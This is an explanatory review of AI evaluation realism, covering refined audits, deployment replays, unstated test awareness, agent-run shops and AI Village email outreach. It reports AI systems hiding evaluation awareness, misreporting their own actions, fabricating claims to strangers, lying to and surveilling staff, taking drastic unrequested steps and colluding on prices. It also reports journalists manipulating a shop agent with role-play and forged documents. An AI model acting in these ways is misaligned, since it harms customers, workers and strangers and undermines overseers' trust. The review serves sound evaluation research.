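Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried using much more computing power for each of the auditor's actions. Suppose an auditor playing a finance manager drafts a message asking the assistant for the payroll file. Before the target sees it, a copy of the target reads the conversation and explains what makes the draft look like part of an audit. It might object that a manager would not describe the company's data policy in the same message that asks the assistant to break it. The auditor then writes a new version, and another call to the same model compares the two and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

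In the main experiments, the auditor writes four drafts of every action and puts each through two rounds of criticism. The best versions then compete in a knockout, and only the winner reaches the target. One turn therefore takes 32 calls (12 to the auditor, 8 for criticism, 11 for comparisons and 1 to the target), compared with two in an ordinary audit.

The team ran 149 seeds on four models and measured the realism win rate against 40 real transcripts. Half of the transcripts came from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and half from sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. The target model itself acted as judge.

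| Target model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Cost per audit, ordinary | Cost per audit, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

All four models found the refined audits harder to spot, but Opus 4.8 still picked them out 93% of the time. The models also stated less awareness of being tested, though the drop was less clear for GPT-5.5, which had seldom stated any. In an earlier version with 11 rounds of criticism, Opus 4.7's average score for stated awareness fell from 0.19 to under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

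The extra realism made an audit 18 to 29 times as expensive. At the averages in the table, running all 149 seeds on Opus 4.8 would cost about $5,000 instead of $215, which is still far less than the cost of the labour behind TheAgentCompany. The table leaves out the cost of an inefficiency in the team's code, which raised their actual spending to as much as $79 per audit. The experiments used about $200,000 of computing, most of it provided by Anthropic, whose models were among those tested.

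Ahlqvist and colleagues also checked whether the money would be better spent on longer audits. They let an ordinary auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches. Its most incriminating attempts drew out more misbehaviour than critique refinement did, but were much less realistic. Even its most realistic attempts on Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of only 18%, against 28% for critique refinement in the same comparison. Longer audits are better for an evaluator who just wants to find bad behaviour, while critique refinement makes sense for one who suspects that a model is behaving well because it has recognised the test.

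### What the refined audits measured

Refinement can also change the subject of a test. For example, changing a request for a payroll file to one for last month's sales figures makes it look more natural, but the test then no longer involves anything confidential. The researchers used judge models to score how closely each audit followed its seed. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1, while the scores for the other three models fell less. The team swapped Opus 4.8 into one role at a time and traced the problem to GPT-5.5's critiques. About 9% of them took the specific aim of the test into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The gains in realism persisted among audits that stayed close to their seeds.

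Scores for concerning behaviour also rose for the two Claude models and Gemini and fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had scored badly largely because it took drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. The refined scenarios put less pressure on it and usually included a person it could contact, so it raised its concerns inside the company. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunter versions of harmful requests but went along with them when they arrived gradually within routine work, often after its reasoning had identified the problem. Opus 4.8 more often reported having taken actions it had not taken.

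These differences are a good argument for making scenarios realistic, because the gradual request is more likely than the blunt one in a real office. But they don't show how much of the change came from lower suspicion, since the refined scenarios also differed in pressure, pace and length.

Critique refinement also has a security weakness, because the model under test helps to write its own test. A model acting to protect later copies of itself could give bad advice or leave a recognisable sign in the wording. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no reasoning of this kind in their experiments, but they did not test for it directly.

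### Putting the target in a real coding harness

The same paper describes DISH, short for Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness, which removes a different group of signs that the environment is a test. An ordinary Petri auditor has to invent the instructions and tool descriptions that a harness would normally supply. DISH runs the target inside a real harness, using Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for GPT-5.5 and Gemini CLI for Gemini. It intercepts the messages between harness and model, so the auditor can still write the user's requests and the tool results. The target sees the harness's real instructions and automatic reminders, but the files and command outputs are still invented.

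On 24 coding seeds, DISH raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were one or two percentage points, too small to be statistically significant with so few seeds. DISH alone did not reduce stated awareness. Adding four rounds of critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5, and cut Opus 4.7's stated awareness from 0.31 to 0.01.

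Many of those seeds involved unusual events, such as a chance for the model to copy itself to another machine. To remove that source of suspicion, the team took the opening requests from 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor simulate everything that followed, so both transcripts in each comparison began with the same ordinary request. Something in the simulated environment still made it recognizable. Neither method alone reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and combining them did not help.

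### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes most of its test environment from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Grader models then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished work.

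The researchers use the share of bad replies as their forecast. In the replays, GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in about 25 of every 100,000 replies. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic and found a rate of 39 per 100,000. Ordinary safety tests rarely allow such a check, because a score on deliberately difficult prompts does not directly predict how often a behavior will occur in normal use.

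The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. In its most prominent result, Deployment Simulation was better than Challenging Prompts, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common with a new model. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), which gave 27 rates that could go up or down. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

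Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody can tell before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 cases, the other method was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Challenging Prompts did slightly better on the 14 smaller changes, with 9 correct against 8. Three of its six misses on large changes involved extremist content, where the models had passed every prompt, so the scores could not move in either direction. The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the real rates and calculated the earlier ones afterward.

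Forecasting the exact rate is harder. The researchers measured error as

error factor = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast)

so a perfect forecast scores 1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, an error factor of 21.

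To find the cause of such misses, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so the replay system was a bigger problem than the age of the conversations. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the production system. They have since corrected a difference in how the replay and production systems generated replies.

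### Imitating tools in a replay

Chats are easier to replay than coding sessions. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, many of which the recording does not cover. Reconnecting the agent to live systems would be realistic, but an unreleased model could then leak data or delete files, which is the behavior the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, as Petri does, but gave it access to the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, and a database of past tool calls and their results. It could also run some commands on the copied code and had read-only access to network services. The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4 judge tried to tell the last part of each real session from its simulated replacement. When the imitating model lacked the extra material, the judge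 mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With the material, this rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a far better result than Petri's, though the two figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI simulated only the end of a real session, while a Petri auditor has to invent the whole conversation. OpenAI also had its own staff's code and records, which no outsider could have assembled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

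### What replays cost

OpenAI describes the main engineering expense as a one-time investment in infrastructure, after which it can reuse the conversations and graders for each new model. Each new batch of conversations brings new privacy risks. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats and business accounts. It removed identifying details automatically and published only aggregate figures.

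These precautions are sensible, but they leave some problems with consent and privacy. Someone who accepts a general data setting may not expect a test to reuse a conversation about an illness or a divorce. The conversation may also describe a relative or colleague who never consented, and a distinctive story can identify a person even without a name. However, the new replies never reach the users, so a replay cannot mislead or upset them as a live test could.

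Protecting privacy also makes the sample less representative. Readers can learn little from the ChatGPT forecasts about businesses, whose conversations OpenAI excluded, or about people who upload files, which its system could not yet process. Smaller projects can ask for volunteers, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did for their 20 Claude Code transcripts. The volunteers allowed only internal use of their transcripts, so other researchers cannot repeat that comparison exactly.

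Forecasts from replays also depend on people using the new model much as they used the old one. A more capable model may attract different requests, and a new tool may create new opportunities for misbehaviour. The ChatGPT replays stop after one reply, so they miss anything that develops as the user responds to the new model. In early experiments, though, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

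Rare events are a more basic limit. If a failure occurs once in *N* conversations, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ

A sample of one million conversations has just under a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Petri, by contrast, lets a researcher write a seed for an event that has never happened, but the result won't show how often it would occur. Ahlqvist and colleagues point to LURE, a method that combines the two approaches by replaying a real agent session and adding a test request at the end.

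Outside evaluators mostly lack such records. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the replays, they correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside evaluators can therefore learn something useful about chat behavior from WildChat without any new loss of privacy, but they can learn much less from it about agents that work with tools.

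### Suspicion that models do not state

Low rates of stated suspicion do not show that a model was fooled. In 8 of Williams and colleagues' 15 tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 never wrote that it might be in an alignment test. But when the researchers asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify the transcripts, the copies labeled more than 99% of those from each test as evaluations. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench, a monitor found stated suspicion in 0% of transcripts, and the copies labeled 100% as evaluations. This result is weaker evidence because the monitor looked for suspicion of an alignment test, and SWE-Bench tests programming ability.

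A model that can identify a test when asked may not have suspected one while taking it. Anthropic looked for unprompted suspicion with natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the translations described the scenario as constructed to manipulate it, even when Claude had not written anything like that. Roborhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports signs of suspicion on 26% of problems in a version of SWE-Bench and in under 1% of real sessions. The translations are interpretations and could be wrong in individual cases, but the difference between these rates is large enough that it is hard to dismiss.

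Recognising a test can also affect a model's behaviour when the model doesn't mention it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) more often in tests than in real use. They then edited the models' written reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The difference in behaviour persisted, at 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. The experiment shows that removing the words need not remove the behaviour, but because the researchers had trained the difference in, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary models.

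Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If an evaluator tunes scenarios until the target stops mentioning tests, the target could therefore still suspect a test just as much without writing it down.

The realism win rate is a better guide because it does not depend on what the target model writes. Its flaw is that models also mistake real conversations for tests. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful chats as fake. A perfect imitation of a harmful request would therefore still be judged fake in most comparisons with ordinary coding sessions. The fair comparison would be with real harmful requests of the same kind, but these are scarce and often private.

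The evidence for Deployment Simulation is stronger. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations. The replays used GPT-5.2's own past conversations, which is an easier test than giving a new model replies in an older model's style. GPT-5.2 stated suspicion of being tested less often in replays (0.007%) than in real conversations (0.018%). A participant in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested this was because tool errors and unexpected file changes, which can prompt such remarks, are more common in real use.

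If a model behaved well only because it recognised the replays, its rates of misbehaviour after release should be consistently higher than forecast. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 rates were higher than forecast, 7 were lower and 1 was the same, which is at most a slight tendency towards higher rates. This is reassuring about misbehaviour common enough to measure, but a model that misbehaved once in ten million conversations, and only when it was confident that nobody was testing it, would produce the same figures.

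## Shops and trading accounts run with real money

Some evaluators have let agents run real businesses to see what people do once they learn that an agent gives discounts to anyone who asks, which a replay of old conversations cannot show. The best-documented series began with a simulation, so readers can see fairly directly what real customers and real money added.

### A simulated vending machine

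*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a simulation built by Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Each agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent finds products with a real search engine, orders them by email and sets the prices. A second AI model plays the worker who stocks the machine. When the agent emails a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply using facts about the company, which never receives the email.

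A formula stands in for the customers. GPT-4o picks a normal price for each product, a normal level of sales, and an elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to price. Each day the program calculates

units sold ≈ normal sales × price factor × calendar and weather factors × variety factor

and then adds some random noise. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, a price 20% above normal would cut sales by 30%. Customers of this kind can decline to buy, but they cannot haggle.

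Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. The averages overstate how well the models did, because net worth includes unsold stock at its wholesale price. Only one of the two best models' ten runs ended with more than the original $500 in cash.

Most failures began when the agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its delivery date. It then told the worker to stock goods that were not there yet and treated the resulting error as a disaster. One Sonnet run declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. Nobody received these messages. Each run took only five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens.

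### The first office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month, when a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran the shop.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting funds | $500 | About $1,000 |
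| Duration | 2,000 messages per run, up to 222 simulated days | About a month |
| Tools | Web search, email, notes, stock and balance checks | Web search, imitation email, notes, Slack, control of prices |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees |
| Human helpers | None | Andon Labs staff, at an hourly charge |
| Limit on spending | The agent's own balance | The shop's balance, with Andon Labs supplying the goods |
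| Result | Average net worth of $2,218 for the best model | A loss of roughly $200 |

Even this shop was partly simulated. The email tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. This kept strangers out of the experiment and avoided the separate problems that agents cause when they write to strangers.

Some of Claudius's failures resembled those in the Vending-Bench transcripts. It invented an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and when a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team, much as the simulated agent had written to the FBI.

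Customers caused new problems. Employees persuaded Claudius to offer discount codes and give some products away. After one of them asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius began selling metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It turned down $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Vending-Bench could not have revealed this payment error because its simulated customers pay automatically, so the agent never has to give them payment instructions.

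### More tools, a manager and tired customers

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what each product had cost, keep records on customers, browse websites and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025).

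Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple rule requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, named Seymour Cash and given the role of chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour Cash tended to share Claudius's weaknesses.

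It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new models and tools. Anthropic mentions that employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so the second phase was in part an easier test than the first. Real customers get bored, learn from one another and move on to other tricks, whereas simulated customers behave the same way in every run.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

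Anthropic offered the shop to the Wall Street Journal in November 2025 to get new people to challenge it. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after it, received deliveries, loaded the shelves and recorded the stock, which the software could not do. She described the three-week trial in an article republished by To Vima.

The first version ran on the same model as the first office shop and kept to its rules while only a few people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius then announced a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, which it gave away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned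 the PlayStation.

After a week Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. The two agents refused to cut prices until a reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making sales. They discussed the document, accepted it, and made everything free again.

Claudius at first needed human approval for its orders and later could spend up to $80 per order without it, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so under either rule a person presumably approved the order. The limit was also weak, since thirteen orders of $80 come to $1,040 and a cap on purchases doesn't stop an agent from giving away what it has already bought.

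The trial is good evidence that a determined group could manipulate both versions. It is weaker evidence about the Claude that customers use, because the head of Anthropic's testing team told Stern that the shop's model had fewer guardrails. The manipulation didn't strictly require real money, since the same journalists could have argued with an agent that ran a pretend shop, but they might not have kept going for 140 messages without a chance of free snacks.

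### Putting the lessons back into the simulation

Andon Labs used its experience with real vending machines to make a harder simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several simulated supermarkets and online stores that other researchers have since built.

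Simulations can also reveal behaviour that a single real shop would miss. Claudius, for example, had no competitor with which to fix prices. In a simulated version reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another. According to Vending Times's *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, while Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Real shops that fix prices could be breaking the law, so evaluators have good reason to study this behaviour only in simulation.

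### Shops with a lease and employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired staff. The shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even.

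The shop had lost around $13,000 by the spring. By September only $60,000 of the original sum remained, and sales were well below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter visited on a sunny afternoon, was the only customer, and had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone even though a human clerk was standing at the counter.

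Customers also bargained with the agent outside the office. Luna gave one customer a sweatshirt worth about $70 in return for a possible YouTube video, then refused a discount to a reporter from NBC News. Ordinary customers may object to this unequal treatment more than colleagues who know the shop is an experiment.

The employees had more to lose. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists Luna's false statements about its own actions and its surveillance of staff as harms that had already happened. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so Luna cannot dismiss anyone on its own. In August one worker lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna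 had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and reassess the worker, and people then reviewed its recommendation and carried it out. These checks protected the worker from a careless decision, but they also make the dismissal weak evidence of what Luna would have done alone.

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the baristas display such purchases on a shelf. Distill Intelligence reports café sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, roughly $5,000. A vending simulation has no kitchen, so it could not have exposed this mistake, although a simulated café with a list of equipment could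 have.

These shops are an expensive way to gather evidence. Rent alone will come to $270,000 over Andon Market's lease, for a single run in one location that nobody can repeat. Andon Labs runs its simulation hundreds of times, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Luna's skill is also hard to separate from the effects of the shop's location, the staff's initiative and the curiosity of people who came to see an AI. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist.

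### Alpha Arena

Unlike a shop, a trading account needs no staff or shelves. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, which gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures, contracts that let a trader bet on prices with borrowed money. After about 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up roughly 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four had lost between 30% and 63%, with GPT-5 losing the most.

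The ranking says very little about skill. Random gains and losses over a short period have a typical size of

spread over the period = yearly spread × √(days ÷ 365)

If the yearly returns of a risky account with borrowed money have a standard deviation of 150%, the standard deviation over 17 days is about 32%. A trader with no skill would then gain 22% or more about a quarter of the time. Among six such traders with independent results, the chance that at least one would do so is about 80%. The real accounts traded the same few coins, so their results were not independent. This makes the ranking less informative, because one market move could help or hurt several models at once. Even a very good trader, whose average yearly profit equals the yearly standard deviation, would need about four years of results to clearly distinguish skill from luck.

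Real money also added little to the measurement. A $10,000 account is too small to move the price of a major cryptocurrency, so a simulated account that followed live prices and charged realistic fees would have produced nearly the same results. Nof1 could then have run each model hundreds of times over many past periods, although a model might have learned old prices in training.

### Promises that a spending limit does not cover

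A shop can lose far more money than it holds because it makes promises to customers, whereas an Alpha Arena account could lose little more than its deposit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. None of the machines had made a meaningful profit. One agent running a "happy hour" offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these credits and paid the $1,000 bill with part of the new credit. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000. The same agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, and it estimated that the happy hour had brought in $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000.

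The agent cancelled happy-hour orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance. Those customers worked at technology companies where people tricked the machine for fun, but members of the public might insist on getting what they ordered. An AI model is not a legal person, so customers would bring any claim against the business that runs it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A court would probably not enforce the sale of a $1 Cybertruck, since the buyer must have known the price was absurd. A laptop at 40% off is a more serious risk because the buyer could reasonably believe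 the offer.

Some laws apply however small the sum. In Project Vend's second phase, an employee proposed that the shop fix the price of onions for January. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. At $2 a pound, the shop would have owed $540. A 1958 US law bans onion futures of any size, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them about it. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, also offered a member of staff $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. A real shop must also collect sales tax, obtain permits and pay payroll tax if it has employees. Vending-Bench includes none of these requirements unless someone adds them.

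### Whether small stakes make a trial safe

Keeping the stakes small does limit financial losses. Claudius lost hundreds of dollars in the first office and over a thousand in the newsroom, which the companies had agreed to risk and could easily afford. But the budget was only one of several protections. People checked purchases, Andon Labs could cancel orders, and most customers knew they were dealing with an experiment. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent proposed to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on behalf of a customer who had made up a million-dollar budget. A spending limit would not have stopped that email, because sending it would have cost nothing.

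A more useful limit would cover everything the agent can commit the business to, including credit, refunds, wages and future deliveries. For example, the checkout software could refuse any sale below cost and cap the total credit outstanding, whatever the agent promised in the chat. This would have prevented most of the happy-hour losses. The evaluator could still record how often the agent tried to exceed the limits, which is usually the more interesting result.

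Small stakes limit what a good result can show. People try harder to cheat an agent when they have more to gain, and an agent that withstands journalists seeking free snacks has not been tested against professional fraudsters seeking a million dollars. A model with harmful goals would also have little reason to reveal them over a fridge of soft drinks, which an evaluator could easily fake. Bad results are more likely to hold at higher stakes. An agent that accepts forged board minutes when a few hundred dollars are at stake has shown that it does not verify documents, and giving it a larger account would not change that.

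Anthropic's Project Deal (2026) kept real stakes but avoided most of the risk. Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Anthropic ran the market several times with different models, but employees honoured the deals from only one run. The other runs let Anthropic compare strong and weak models without anyone handing over their belongings again.

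## Agents given real email accounts and contact with strangers

Project Vend kept strangers out of its first shop experiment by giving the agent an imitation email tool. AI Village, which the non-profit Sage has run in public since April 2025, gives its agents real email accounts. Sage wants to see how agents handle open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Most of these goals involve contacting people, many of whom have nothing to do with the experiment.

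### How AI Village works

Each agent in the AI Village has its own computer with internet access, a Google account with Gmail, and access to a group chat with the other agents. The operators set a new goal every week or every few weeks, and anyone can watch the agents work on it. The project began with four agents and had more than 15 by June 2026. That month, *How the AI Village works*, by the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith, put the cost of computing and infrastructure at about $10,000 a month. A high-quality copy of a workplace program such as Slack can cost as much as running the Village for 30 months. The Village is cheap partly because it uses the existing internet as its environment, including the people who read the agents' emails.

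The operators usually send one message to start a goal and one to four more during the week, because they want to see what the agents do alone. They step in when they notice a serious problem. When they asked the agents to run an experiment on human volunteers, they had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* One agent, GPT-5, drafted a survey that falsely promised both, but never sent it to anyone, according to AI Village's *Research Robots*. The agents did collect 39 of the 126 responses they needed for another survey. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, they then found that they had never built the conditions they meant to compare, so the volunteers had given their time to a study that could not answer its question.

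### Emails to charities and journalists

In autumn 2025 the agents worked on reducing global poverty, for which they built a tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits. They then worked on making a popular daily puzzle game, and built a word game. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting the tool and the game to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

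Heifer International was the only charity that answered, and two of its representatives separately declined the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents about the refusal but added that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although the model's own notes still recorded the rejection. To promote the game, the agents made up testimonials, user numbers and teachers who used it in class. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate emails and no inaccurate ones. This is weak evidence that it was more honest, because the Claude agents often started making inaccurate claims only after five to ten emails.

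Tekofsky found no stated intent to deceive in the Claude agents' reasoning. A wider review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. An evaluator who looked only for stated intent would therefore have missed most of the false emails.

The undelivered emails were as useful as the delivered ones for judging the agents' honesty. A sandboxed mail tool would have produced nearly the same evidence without bothering anyone, and a simulated charity could have sent a refusal as polite as Heifer's. The operators published these findings on 21 November, but they did not tell the agents to stop writing to strangers until more people complained a month later.

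### The Christmas thank-you emails

On 22 December 2025, the operators asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act was to count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. The agents mostly wrote thank-you emails to programmers and educators, but counted an act as complete once they had checked that the email was in the sent folder. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), on the Village's website, reports 157 acts by Christmas Day and mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs. The summary, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, also refers to hundreds of emails, so the exact number sent is uncertain.

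One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the text standard UTF-8. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the incident from the Village's public records. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his code changes, which reveals the author's email address. It then thanked Pike for four decades of work. Pike posted the email online with a string of obscenities about the AI industry, adding, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

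Other recipients were annoyed too. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed it. Hickey, in *Thanks AI!*, answered his email with a sarcastic letter of thanks to AI companies. People who complain in public are not a representative sample. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little time, and if each of the 157 emails took a minute to read, the recipients lost less than three hours in total. But much of the anger was about receiving gratitude from a machine. Binksmith acknowledged that people had reacted more negatively than the operators would have predicted.

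On 26 December the operators told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, and the operators forbade those too. The operators later added a tool that agents must use to request approval before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people. The agent submits the recipient and the text, and the operators approve the message only if they think it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents still don't need permission to answer people who write to them or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

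Contact with real people did not reliably convince the agents that their situation was real. Tekofsky reports that agents in late 2025 assumed they were in training or an evaluation more often than earlier agents did. Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as 31 December 2025 "in this simulation". The Village may therefore have burdened strangers by giving agents live access, without always getting the main benefit that evaluators seek from realism.

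### Two weeks of attacks by volunteers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) also gave agents real email accounts, but most of the people who dealt with the agents were researchers who had volunteered to try to break them. The six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated virtual computer with unrestricted use of the command line, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and an owner whose instructions were supposed to take priority. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks.

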